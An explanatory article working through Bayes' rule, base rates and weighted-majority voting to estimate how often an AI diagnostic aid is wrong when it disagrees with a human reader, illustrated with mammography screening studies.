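# When a person and an AI aid disagree: the Bayesian evidence about which one is wrong

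## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In many kinds of work, a person and an AI system now judge the same case. A radiologist reads a mammogram that software has also scored, and a judge has a computed estimate of whether a defendant will be rearrested. Usually the two answers match. When they differ, someone has to decide which to believe. A first step is to use probability theory to calculate, from how often each is right, how likely the AI system is to be the one that is wrong.

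Suppose a clinician reads a scan as clear and software flags the same scan as suspicious. There is a tumour or there isn't, so exactly one of them is wrong. How much can we conclude from the disagreement alone about which one is wrong?

An *aid* is an AI system that gives a person its own answer on a case the person also judges. A *disagreement* occurs when the person answers without seeing the aid's answer and the two answers differ.

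Radiologists and AI software disagree daily in breast screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed a German programme in which the radiologist reads first. If the radiologist finds nothing but the software rates the images highly suspicious, the software shows an alert, which the radiologist accepts or rejects. Alerts appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer. At least 9% of the 2,233 alerts were therefore right, and the true share could be higher because some rejected alerts may also have been right.

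*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports another German study, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without access to the software's score. The software caught 102 of the 115 cancers. However, 861 examinations went to a review panel only because the software had flagged them, and 10 of those were cancers. So an aid can find nearly nine in ten cancers and still be wrong in almost all the cases that it alone flags. Explaining why requires a few terms.

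### Four outcomes in a thousand cases

Suppose the aid, working alone, answers 90% of cases correctly and the human 80%. We call these their *accuracies* and write them *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8. Suppose also that the human does equally well on the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the aid is right on 900, and the human is right on 80% of those, or 720. The human is also right on 80 of the 100 cases the aid gets wrong.

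| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| **Aid wrong** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

With only two possible answers, the person and the aid agree in the 20 cases that both get wrong. They disagree in 260 cases. The person is wrong in 180 of these and the aid is wrong in the other 80, or about 31%.

The numbers are invented, but real records divide in the same way. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets, including skin lesions, colonoscopies and deepfake videos. People and AI systems disagreed in about a third of cases, with the AI system right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to committees of three human raters and to the language model Claude Sonnet. Only the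 humans were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%. When exactly one party was right, the AI system was wrong about 38% of the time in Berger's data and 45% in Shi's. The invented aid is further ahead of its human partner than these real ones were.

### From prior to posterior

The *prior* is the probability that the aid is wrong before anyone learns whether the answers match. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 0.1. The *posterior* is the probability after taking the evidence into account. Learning that the answers differ rules out the 740 cases of agreement, and the aid is wrong in 80 of the remaining 260, so the posterior is 0.31. The disagreement roughly triples the probability that the aid is wrong, but the aid is still more likely to be right than the person.

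The same step is easier with *odds*, a probability divided by one minus that probability. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and the prior of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

The weight of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the aid is wrong and the evidence is the disagreement. When the aid is wrong the two disagree in 80 cases out of 100. When it is right they disagree in 180 out of 900, or 20 in 100. The ratio is 4. Bayes' rule then says that posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. With *W* for "the aid is wrong" and *D* for "the two disagree":

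$$\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(\text{not }W\mid D)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(D\mid \text{not }W)}$$

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives *P(W | D)* = *P(W)* × *P(D | W)* / *P(D)*. The same holds for "not *W*", and dividing the first expression by the second cancels *P(D)*. In the example, multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%, as in the table. The same multiplication gives the general formula for any two accuracies.

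### When "yes" and "no" are not equally reliable

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an observer is good at spotting tumours but bad at clearing healthy patients, or the reverse. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that get a "yes", *specificity* is the share of cases without it that get a "no", and the *base rate*, π, is the share of all cases with the condition.

Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, works through a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.93. A positive result is 0.72/0.07, or 10.3, times as probable in a man with the cancer as in a man without it. For an 80-year-old, Habibzadeh assumes a prior probability of cancer of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. A positive result raises the odds to about 41 to 1, or a probability of 98%. For a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5%, the same result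 gives a probability of less than 5%. The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both men, so the difference comes from the prior, or base rate. The base rate is also the main reason so few of the software's lone flags in the Lehnen study were cancers.

A low base rate also distorts comparisons of accuracy. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on 115,973 past screens from the UK. The base rate was 1.7%, including cancers that surfaced up to 39 months later. Counting those later cancers is why the sensitivities look so low, at 0.541 for the software and 0.437 for the first human reader. The specificities were 0.943 and 0.952. At that base rate, overall accuracy is about 93.6% for the software and 94.3% for the human. The software found more cancers but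 has the lower accuracy because it raised more false alarms among people without cancer, who are by far the larger group. A program that called every scan clear would have a higher accuracy than either, at 98.3%.

In the running example, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 for the aid and both 0.8 for the human, so one number per party is enough for now.

### Separate evidence, and why the human answers first

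The table also depends on *conditional independence*, which means that once we know the truth of a case, one party's answer gives no further information about the other's. The human is right in 720 of the aid's 900 successes and in 80 of its 100 failures, which is 80% either way. The two answers are still related, matching in 740 cases out of 1,000, because both parties are usually right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical setting where the assumption is plausible, in which the AI system draws on historical records and laboratory results while the physician draws on what is visible at the bedside. If both rely on the same test result, a physician who treats the AI system's answer as a second opinion counts that result twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. It may be common, since the humans and the model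 in the study by Shi and colleagues were both wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

Some overlap of that kind is unavoidable. A workplace can prevent one party from copying the other, but only if the human commits to an answer before seeing the aid's.

Suppose the human in the table sees the aid's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. The 260 disagreements fall to 130, and the aid is wrong in 40 of them, which is still 31%. But agreement is now much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because 60 of 870 shared answers are wrong (about 7%), compared with 20 of 740 before (under 3%). The human is also now right in 850 of 1,000 cases. Anyone who treats that 85% as the human's own accuracy and repeats the calculation gets a 39% chance that the aid is wrong in a disagreement, when the true figure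 is 31%. If the human copied the aid in every case, the human would score 90% and add no evidence.

Real readers do copy an AI aid, though how much varies considerably. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI system's flags from the start, and others saw them only after recording a provisional reading. Those who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for the second group. The second group changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the flags, so 65% is close to the rate for radiologists working without the AI. The gap is modest, and it is not very certain because there were so few participants.

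An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Under conditional independence, there would be no drop. However, the experimenters built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary practice.

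A clinician's opinion can also influence the AI's. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 published case records, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached, and told the models to do their own analysis regardless. Attaching an expert's notes raised the share of runs in which model and clinician had at least three candidate diagnoses in common from 65.8% to 93.5%. When the notes left out the true diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average across 21 model configurations. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting showed none. A chatbot that has read the doctor's notes may therefore not give an independent second opinion, even if the doctor wrote them before consulting it.

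### Bias or reasonable policy

Whether people defer too much to machines depends on the probability that the machine is wrong when they defer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, measures this bias using an approach proposed in an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which counts the cases in which a person abandons a correct initial answer for the system's wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a fuller scheme that also credits a person for switching from a wrong answer to a right one. Under that scheme, appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is correct and not when it is incorrect.

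In the table, a person who switches to the aid's answer in all 260 disagreements abandons 80 correct answers, the worst possible score on the Goddard count. That person also gains 180 correct answers, so their accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Someone who never switches has no automation bias on this measure and stays at 80%. If the two accuracies are the only information available, always switching is the best policy, even though it looks the most biased on this measure.

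Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to case-by-case scoring for much the same reason. Teams often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI system alone, which suggests that people follow the system too little. But case-by-case scoring of the same experiments shows the main loss coming from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI system's answer when it differs from their own earlier one, and compare this with how often an ideal Bayesian with the same information would do so. An ideal Bayesian who knew only the two accuracies from the table would choose the AI system's answer in 100% of these disagreements.

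It can be lower when the person knows more about the case at hand, as people usually do. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" view, which treats an accurate AI system's output as one reason to weigh with the others, not as a replacement for a person's own judgement. This fits the Bayesian picture well enough. A person who knows only the track records should start at 31%, and further evidence, such as a visible artefact on the scan, can change that figure a lot.

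What to do about the patient also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a radiologist who thinks a flag is 90% likely to be false may still be right to order more imaging. Habibzadeh's review includes an index that weights the two kinds of mistake by their relative harm. The calculations below treat them as equally harmful, so the better answer is the more probable one.

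## The chance that the aid is wrong when errors are independent

The count of 1,000 cases works for any two accuracies once letters replace the numbers. The aid is right in a share *a* of cases and the human in a share *h*. If their errors are independent, the share of each kind of case is a simple product:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | *ah* | *a*(1 − *h*) |
| **Aid wrong** | (1 − *a*)*h* | (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) |

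On a yes/no question, the two disagree only when exactly one of them is right:

$$P(D)=a(1-h)+(1-a)h$$

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) derives the same expression as part of a model of how an aid loses people's trust by contradicting them. The proof omits one requirement. Even when the two answers are conditionally independent given the truth, the products are exact only if at least one party is equally accurate on positive and negative cases. Otherwise, both may be less accurate on, say, scans with tumours, and their errors will coincide more often than the products imply. In the running example, both parties meet this requirement.

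Two of the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled allow a rough check of whether errors are independent. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time and the AI system 87%. With independent errors, they would disagree in 49% of cases, which matches the actual rate. In the other, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were right 88% of the time and the AI system 84%. The expected rate of disagreement was 24%, and the actual rate was 22%.

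The chance that the aid is wrong, given a disagreement, is the share of cases in which only the human is right divided by the share in which the two disagree:

$$P(W\mid D)=\frac{(1-a)h}{(1-a)h+a(1-h)}$$

For the running example this is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31, as before. The odds are simpler still:

$$\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(\text{not }W\mid D)}=\frac{(1-a)h}{a(1-h)}=\frac{h/(1-h)}{a/(1-a)}$$

When the two disagree, the odds that the aid is wrong equal the human's odds of being right divided by the aid's odds of being right. In the running example, the human's odds are 4 to 1 and the aid's are 9 to 1, so the odds that the aid is wrong are 4 to 9.

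The same expression is also Bayes' rule, with prior odds of (1 − *a*)/*a* and a likelihood ratio of *h*/(1 − *h*). If the aid is wrong, the human disagrees with it by being right, which has probability *h*. If the aid is right, the human disagrees by being wrong, which has probability 1 − *h*. The strength of the evidence therefore depends only on how often the human is right. The likelihood ratio is 4 for a human who is right 80% of the time, 19 for one who is right 95% of the time, and 1 for someone who flips a coin. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, with a ratio of 1.04, so a disagreement with one of them should raise the chance that the aid is wrong only from 13.0% to 13.5%.

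Agreement lowers the chance that the aid is wrong. The likelihood ratio is (1 − *h*)/*h*, here 1/4, so the odds fall from 1/9 to 1/36 and the probability from 0.10 to 0.027. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, note that agreement indicates a correct answer as long as each party does better than chance. The exact requirement under independence is slightly weaker, namely that the two accuracies add up to more than 1.

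The table gives the results for the running example and six other pairs.

| Aid's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Share of cases with a disagreement | Chance the aid is wrong, before comparing | After a disagreement | After agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.027 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
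| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.344 |

In both of the last two rows, the aid is four percentage points more accurate than the human, but the results differ greatly. This is because a small lead in accuracy gives a large lead in the odds of being right when accuracy is close to 100%. An aid with 99% accuracy makes a fifth as many errors as a human with 95% accuracy, while an aid with 60% accuracy makes nearly as many errors as a human with 56%.

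### More likely to be wrong, but still the better bet

A disagreement raises the chance that the aid is wrong whenever the human does better than chance, because *h*/(1 − *h*) is then greater than 1. But the aid is more likely to be wrong than right only if the human is the more accurate of the two. For example, when an aid with 99% accuracy disagrees with a human with 80% accuracy, the chance that the aid is wrong rises from 1% to about 4%, so the aid is still right about 96% of the time.

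The disagreement also raises the odds that the human is wrong, and by a larger factor. In the running example, the human starts with a 20% chance of being wrong, or odds of 1 to 4. The aid's odds of being right are 9 to 1, so the disagreement multiplies the human's odds of being wrong by 9, to 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. If only the two accuracies and the fact of a yes/no disagreement are known, a more accurate aid is therefore always more likely to be right than the human.

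An aid that is more accurate than the human is right in more than half of their disagreements, whether or not their errors are independent. Cases that both get right add equally to the aid's accuracy *a* and the human's accuracy *h*. The difference *a* − *h* is therefore the share of cases in which only the aid is right, minus the share in which only the human is right. If *a* is greater than *h*, the first share must be larger. The independence assumption is needed only to calculate how far above half the figure is.

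To do better than the aid, the human has to know something about which disagreements are the aid's mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the exact condition for cases where the aid is more accurate than the human and the final decision always keeps an answer that both gave. The pair is then more accurate than either the human or the aid alone if and only if the aid is wrong in more than half of the cases in which the human overrules it.

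They test the idea on seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, then saw an AI system's answer (a simulated one in most of the studies), and then made a final decision. In all seven, the more accurate party was right in most of the disagreements, which follows necessarily from the arithmetic above. In the four studies where the AI system was more accurate, it was wrong in 1,188 of 3,204 disagreements, or 37%. Clinicians kept their own answer in 2,358 of the 3,204, and the AI system was wrong in 43% of those cases. Clinicians therefore had some skill in choosing when to overrule the AI system, but it was still right in most of the cases where they did. In all four studies, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI system alone.

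Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit this well, because clinicians across the four studies kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI system contradicted them. The problem is that they also kept 66% of their wrong answers.

The human may know what kind of case this is, and the formula should then use the accuracies for that kind. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts cases into the same four groups and finds that errors cluster by task on some datasets, with AI stronger at detecting technical threats and people at screening for social manipulation. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time overall but only 70% of the time on a recognisable kind of scan, where the human is right 80% of the time. The odds that the aid is wrong are then 4 divided by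 7/3, or 12 to 7, which is a probability of 63%. The human's answer can also be more likely to be right if the aid's "yes" is much less reliable than its "no", or if the human's confidence is unusually high and the aid's is not.

### More than two possible answers

Many questions have more than two possible answers, such as which of four diseases a patient has. The person and the aid can then both be wrong and still disagree.

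Suppose there are four options and each party's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong ones. In the running example of 3,000 cases, only the aid is right in 540, only the human is right in 240, and both are wrong in 60. When both are wrong, they happen to pick the same wrong option a third of the time, so they agree in 20 of those cases and disagree in 40. That makes 820 disagreements in total. The aid is wrong in 280 of them (34%), but the human is right in only 240 (29%).

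When the two disagree on a question with two options, the aid is wrong exactly when the human is right. With four options, the aid is also wrong in the 40 cases where both give different wrong answers. That number is small here because both are usually right. On a harder four-option task, where the aid is right half the time and the human 40% of the time, only the aid is right in 300 of 1,000 cases, only the human is right in 200, and they give two different wrong answers in another 200. The aid is therefore wrong in 57% of disagreements. Someone who concludes that the aid is probably wrong, and so keeps the human's answer, has a 29% chance of being right instead of 43%. It might be sensible to look for a third answer, but if the choice is between these two, the aid's is still better.

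The likelihood ratio changes only a little. With *K* options, a human facing a wrong aid fails to disagree only by choosing the aid's particular wrong option, which has probability (1 − *h*)/(*K* − 1). Hence

$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(D\mid \text{not }W)}=\frac{1-\frac{1-h}{K-1}}{1-h}=\frac{1}{1-h}-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For *K* = 2 this reduces to *h*/(1 − *h*). For a human with 80% accuracy it is 4 with two options and 4.67 with four, and it never exceeds 5 however many options there are. It is above 1 whenever the human's accuracy is better than chance, which is 1/*K*. The number of options doesn't change the comparison between the two answers, which at 240 to 540 is still 4 to 9.

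Agreement is much stronger evidence that an answer is right when a question has four options instead of two, because independent errors seldom match when several wrong answers are possible. With four options, 20 of the 2,180 shared answers are wrong, or 0.9%, compared with 2.7% on a yes/no question.

That depends on errors being spread evenly across the wrong answers, and real questions often have one tempting wrong answer. In the appendix that derives the disagreement rate, Amin and colleagues point out that with more than two answers no equally simple formula exists, because the result depends on which wrong answer each party picks. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) describes the extreme case for repeated votes, in which every error falls on the same option and a multiple-choice question is in effect a yes/no question. In the running example, this hardly affects disagreements,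 since both parties are wrong in only 2% of cases. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is wrong is 31% if they always fall for the same wrong option and 36% if they never do. Agreement is more sensitive, and the chance that the shared answer is wrong ranges from zero to 2.7%.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffle the option labels before combining the answers of several language models, which spreads each model's errors evenly across the labels. Two models can still choose the same tempting wrong option after shuffling, so independence remains a further assumption.

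### Weighting votes by log-odds

Dividing one party's odds by the other's is a special case of an older result about committees. Suppose several people vote on a yes/no question, their errors are independent, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed how to make the group right as often as possible. Each voter with accuracy *p* gets the weight

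$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the answer with the larger total wins. The weight is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Shapley and Grofman found that the same mathematics had already turned up in pattern recognition and automata theory. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) identifies the rule with naive Bayes, a standard machine-learning method that treats every piece of evidence as independent of the others.

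In natural logarithms, the aid's weight is 2.20 and the human's is 1.39. When they disagree, the difference of 0.81 in the aid's favour corresponds to odds of 9 to 4 that the aid is right. With only two voters, the one with the larger weight always decides, so the human's vote never changes which answer to choose. The vote does greatly change how much to trust the aid's answer, which is 97% likely to be right if the human agrees and 69% likely if not.

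Treating the person and the aid as equals lowers accuracy. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that if a coin toss settles each disagreement, a pair's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies. Here that average is 85%, five percentage points lower than following the aid every time.

More elaborate rules don't come with a guarantee either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers agents who report calibrated probabilities, meaning that 80% of the cases an agent rates at 80% turn out to be "yes". It proves that any fixed rule for turning those reports into a yes/no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent, unless the rule essentially always follows the same agent. This is a worst-case result, so such a rule may still do well in a particular workplace, but it would have to be tested there.

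Weaker voters can affect the decision once there are three voters. Shapley and Grofman give the example of voters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, and since the first two add up to only 0.61, the best voter should decide alone. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 0.65, the first two weights add up to 1.02, so those voters can outvote the third and a simple majority becomes the best rule.

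In the running example, suppose a second human is also right 80% of the time and independent of the other two. If this person sides with the first human, the odds that the aid is wrong rise from 4/9 to 16/9, a probability of 64%. If this person sides with the aid, the probability falls to 10%. Berger and colleagues propose having a second human break the tie whenever the first human and the AI system differ. With these accuracies, this procedure would be right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the aid alone. However, the gain depends on the two humans making different mistakes, and they cite evidence that people's decisions correlate more with each other's than with a machine's.

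Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2001), in *Optimal decision rules for fixed-size committees in polychotomous choice situations*, extended the theory of optimal voting to more than two options. When there are *K* options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, a voter with accuracy *p* gets the weight log[(*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)]. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) and Ai and colleagues give the same formula. The extra options add log(*K* − 1) to every voter's weight, so when two voters disagree, the added terms cancel and the more accurate voter still decides. Ai and colleagues prove that the weighted vote beats every single member unless one is exceptionally strong, but in a group of two, the more accurate member already meets that condition.

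With three voters, the extra term can change which answer is more likely to be right. Suppose an expert with 90% accuracy gives one answer and two people with 70% accuracy both give another. On a yes/no question, the expert has a 62% chance of being right. With four options, the pair's answer has a 63% chance of being right and the expert's has a 35% chance, because two independent voters would rarely choose the same wrong option.

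## How the base rate and the direction of the disagreement change the answer

In a yes/no disagreement, either the aid answers "yes" and the human "no", or the reverse. The formula based on overall accuracy gives the same probability that the aid is right in both cases. That figure is an average, and when the condition is rare, the probabilities for the two cases differ widely.

Suppose the aid still has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, but the human now has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. This human misses a fifth of tumours but rarely raises a false alarm. The base rate is 1%. If the two make independent errors among the people with tumours, and also among those without (an assumption that a later section relaxes), 20,000 cases divide like this:

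| | Tumour present | Tumour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both answer "yes"** | 144 | 99 | 243 |
| **Only the aid answers "yes"** | 36 | 1,881 | 1,917 |
| **Only the human answers "yes"** | 16 | 891 | 907 |
| **Both answer "no"** | 4 | 16,929 | 16,933 |
| **Total** | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

When only the aid answers "yes", it is wrong in 1,881 of 1,917 cases, or 98%. When only the human answers "yes", the aid is wrong in 16 of 907 cases, or 2%. With overall accuracies of 90% for the aid and about 95% for the human, the earlier formula gives a 67% chance that the aid is wrong. That is correct across all 2,824 disagreements, but far from the rate for either kind.

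When the person and the aid agree, the chance that they are wrong also depends on their answer. They are wrong 41% of the time when both say "yes" and in about 1 case in 4,000 when both say "no".

### A formula for each direction

Write *se* for sensitivity and *sp* for specificity, with subscripts A for the aid and H for the human. If only the aid answers "yes", it is wrong when the condition is absent. For that to happen, the aid must raise a false alarm and the human must correctly clear the case, which happens in a share (1 − π)(1 − *sp*<sub>A</sub>)*sp*<sub>H</sub> of all cases. The aid is right when the condition is present, the aid detects it and the human misses it, a share of π*se*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *se*<sub>H</sub>). Hence

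$$P(W\mid \text{aid yes, human no})=\frac{(1-\pi)(1-sp_A)\,sp_H}{(1-\pi)(1-sp_A)\,sp_H+\pi\,se_A(1-se_H)}$$

If only the human answers "yes", the aid is wrong when the condition is present, and the same reasoning gives

$$P(W\mid \text{aid no, human yes})=\frac{\pi(1-se_A)\,se_H}{\pi(1-se_A)\,se_H+(1-\pi)\,sp_A(1-sp_H)}$$

With the accuracies above, the chance that the aid is wrong depends on the base rate as follows:

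| Base rate | Only the aid answers "yes" | Only the human answers "yes" | Formula using overall accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 35% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The values in the last column change because the human's overall accuracy changes with the base rate. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains that overall accuracy is sensitivity times the base rate plus specificity times one minus the base rate, so it falls as a condition becomes more common when specificity is higher than sensitivity. This human's accuracy drops from about 95% at a base rate of 1% to 87.5% at 50%.

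At a base rate of 50%, the aid is more accurate than the person overall, but it is more likely to be wrong than right when it answers "no" and the person answers "yes". A person who always followed the aid would be right in 90% of cases, compared with almost 92% for one who chose "yes" in every disagreement. In the weighted vote described earlier, the weaker of two voters could never change the decision because each voter had a single weight for both answers. With separate weights for "yes" and "no", a pair can be more accurate than its better member.

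The direction of the disagreement can matter even when the human's sensitivity and specificity are equal. In the original running example, where both were 0.80, the chance that the aid is wrong is 31% in each direction only if the base rate is 50%. At a base rate of 1%, 31% is the weighted average of 98% when only the aid gives a "yes" and 0.4% when only the aid gives a "no".

### The base rate at which the better answer changes

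When only the aid answers "yes", the two answers are equally likely to be right if the two terms in the denominator of the first formula are equal. Solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi^*=\frac{(1-sp_A)\,sp_H}{(1-sp_A)\,sp_H+se_A(1-se_H)}=\frac{0.095}{0.095+0.18}\approx 0.345$$

When only the human answers "yes", the same step gives 0.045/0.125, or 36%. So if the base rate is below 34.5%, the "no" is more likely to be right, whichever of them gives it, and if it is above 36%, the "yes" is more likely to be right. The aid is more likely to be right in both directions only in the narrow range between those two rates. The range is wider when one party is clearly better at both tasks. With the original human, it runs from 31% to 69%.

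Likelihood ratios explain why the base rate matters so much. If the aid says "yes" and the human says "no", the aid's answer multiplies the odds of a tumour by 0.90/0.10, or 9, and the human's multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. Together they multiply the odds by about 1.9. If the human says "yes" and the aid says "no", the human's answer multiplies the odds by 16 and the aid's divides them by 9, so together they multiply the odds by about 1.8. In both cases the two answers nearly cancel, so the odds stay close to what they were before anyone looked. If 1% of patients have a tumour, a patient the two disagree about has a just under 2% chance of having one.

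When a condition is rare, so many people don't have it that even a careful observer's false alarms outnumber the real cases the other observer misses.

Screening records show this cancellation quite clearly. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, screening found cancer in 0.75% of the women. Of the examinations that only the software flagged, 1.2% were cancers. Subtracting the software's flags from the total leaves 1,041 examinations that at least one of the two radiologists flagged and the software did not. Thirteen of these, also 1.2%, were cancers. The software was therefore wrong in about 99% of disagreements when it said "yes" and in about 1% when it said "no". Putting the study's sensitivities and specificities into the two formulas gives 99.1% and 1.0%. Neither the records nor the calculation includes cancers that everyone missed.

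The German programme that Eisemann and colleagues followed included a comparison group of 201,079 women whose radiologists never saw the software's output, although the software ran in the background. In this group, radiologists sent a review panel 5,454 examinations that the software had rated normal. Cancer was detected in 25 of these (0.46%), compared with 0.60% in the whole group. These women were therefore slightly less likely to have a detected cancer than the average participant, even though a radiologist had found something suspicious.

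### Which base rate to use

The base rate used in the formulas should be the share of cases with the condition among those that reach this person and this aid. That share may differ greatly from the share in the general population or in the dataset used to test the aid.

The base rate in a dataset can be far from the rate in the clinic, as it is for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, describe an earlier public dataset with 100 images showing early cancerous or precancerous growths and 100 without. In routine check-ups they expect about one such image for every 100 normal ones. With the accuracies in the running table, a buyer who took the base rate from the balanced set would put the chance that a flag raised only by the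 aid is wrong at 35%, when in the clinic it would be 98%.

Jaspers and colleagues ran a competition to measure performance at the realistic rate. Eleven teams submitted systems, and the organisers repeatedly resampled the test images to keep the ratio at 1 to 100. For most systems, only a small share of flags were right. One team's system looked strong on its own training data, but at a threshold that caught 90% of the growths in a separate set, only 1.1% of its flags were right, about the same as if it had chosen images at random.

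A mistake in the base rate multiplies the odds that the true answer is "yes" by a fixed factor. Using 50% instead of 1% multiplies them by 99, because the odds are 1 to 1 at 50% and 1 to 99 at 1%. Small mistakes usually matter much less. Using 2% instead of 1% lowers the chance that the aid's lone "yes" is wrong from 98% to 96%. The base rate needs more care near the point where the better answer changes. Using 40% instead of 30% lowers that chance from 55% to 44%, which reverses the decision.

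**Referral** raises the base rate because someone has already found a reason for concern. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* looks at breast lesions that radiologists had classed as suspicious. Of the 16 lesions that the radiologists put in the lowest suspicious category but the software scored high, 7 were malignant. Of the 41 that the radiologists considered more suspicious but the software scored low, 8 were malignant. If the lower rating counts as a "no", the software was wrong in 56% of the first group and 20% of the second, compared with 99% and 1% in the screening study. The groups are small and a low rating isn't quite a "no", but the two error rates are closer together here, as the formulas predict.

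Triage can change the base rate too. Across both groups in the German programme, the software rated 57% of examinations as normal, and only 45 of the 2,881 detected cancers were in those examinations. If radiologists read only the remaining examinations, the base rate of detected cancer would rise from 0.6% to 1.4%.

If the same aid triages the cases and then gives an answer, its evidence can be counted twice. In the table of 20,000 cases, the aid flags 2,160, of which 180 are tumours, so a human who sees only flagged cases faces a base rate of 8.3%. The aid has said "yes" to all of these cases, so among them its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. With those values, the formula still gives a 98% chance that the aid is wrong when the human disagrees. Someone who enters the new base rate but keeps the aid's original 0.90 and 0.90 counts the "yes" twice and gets 85%.

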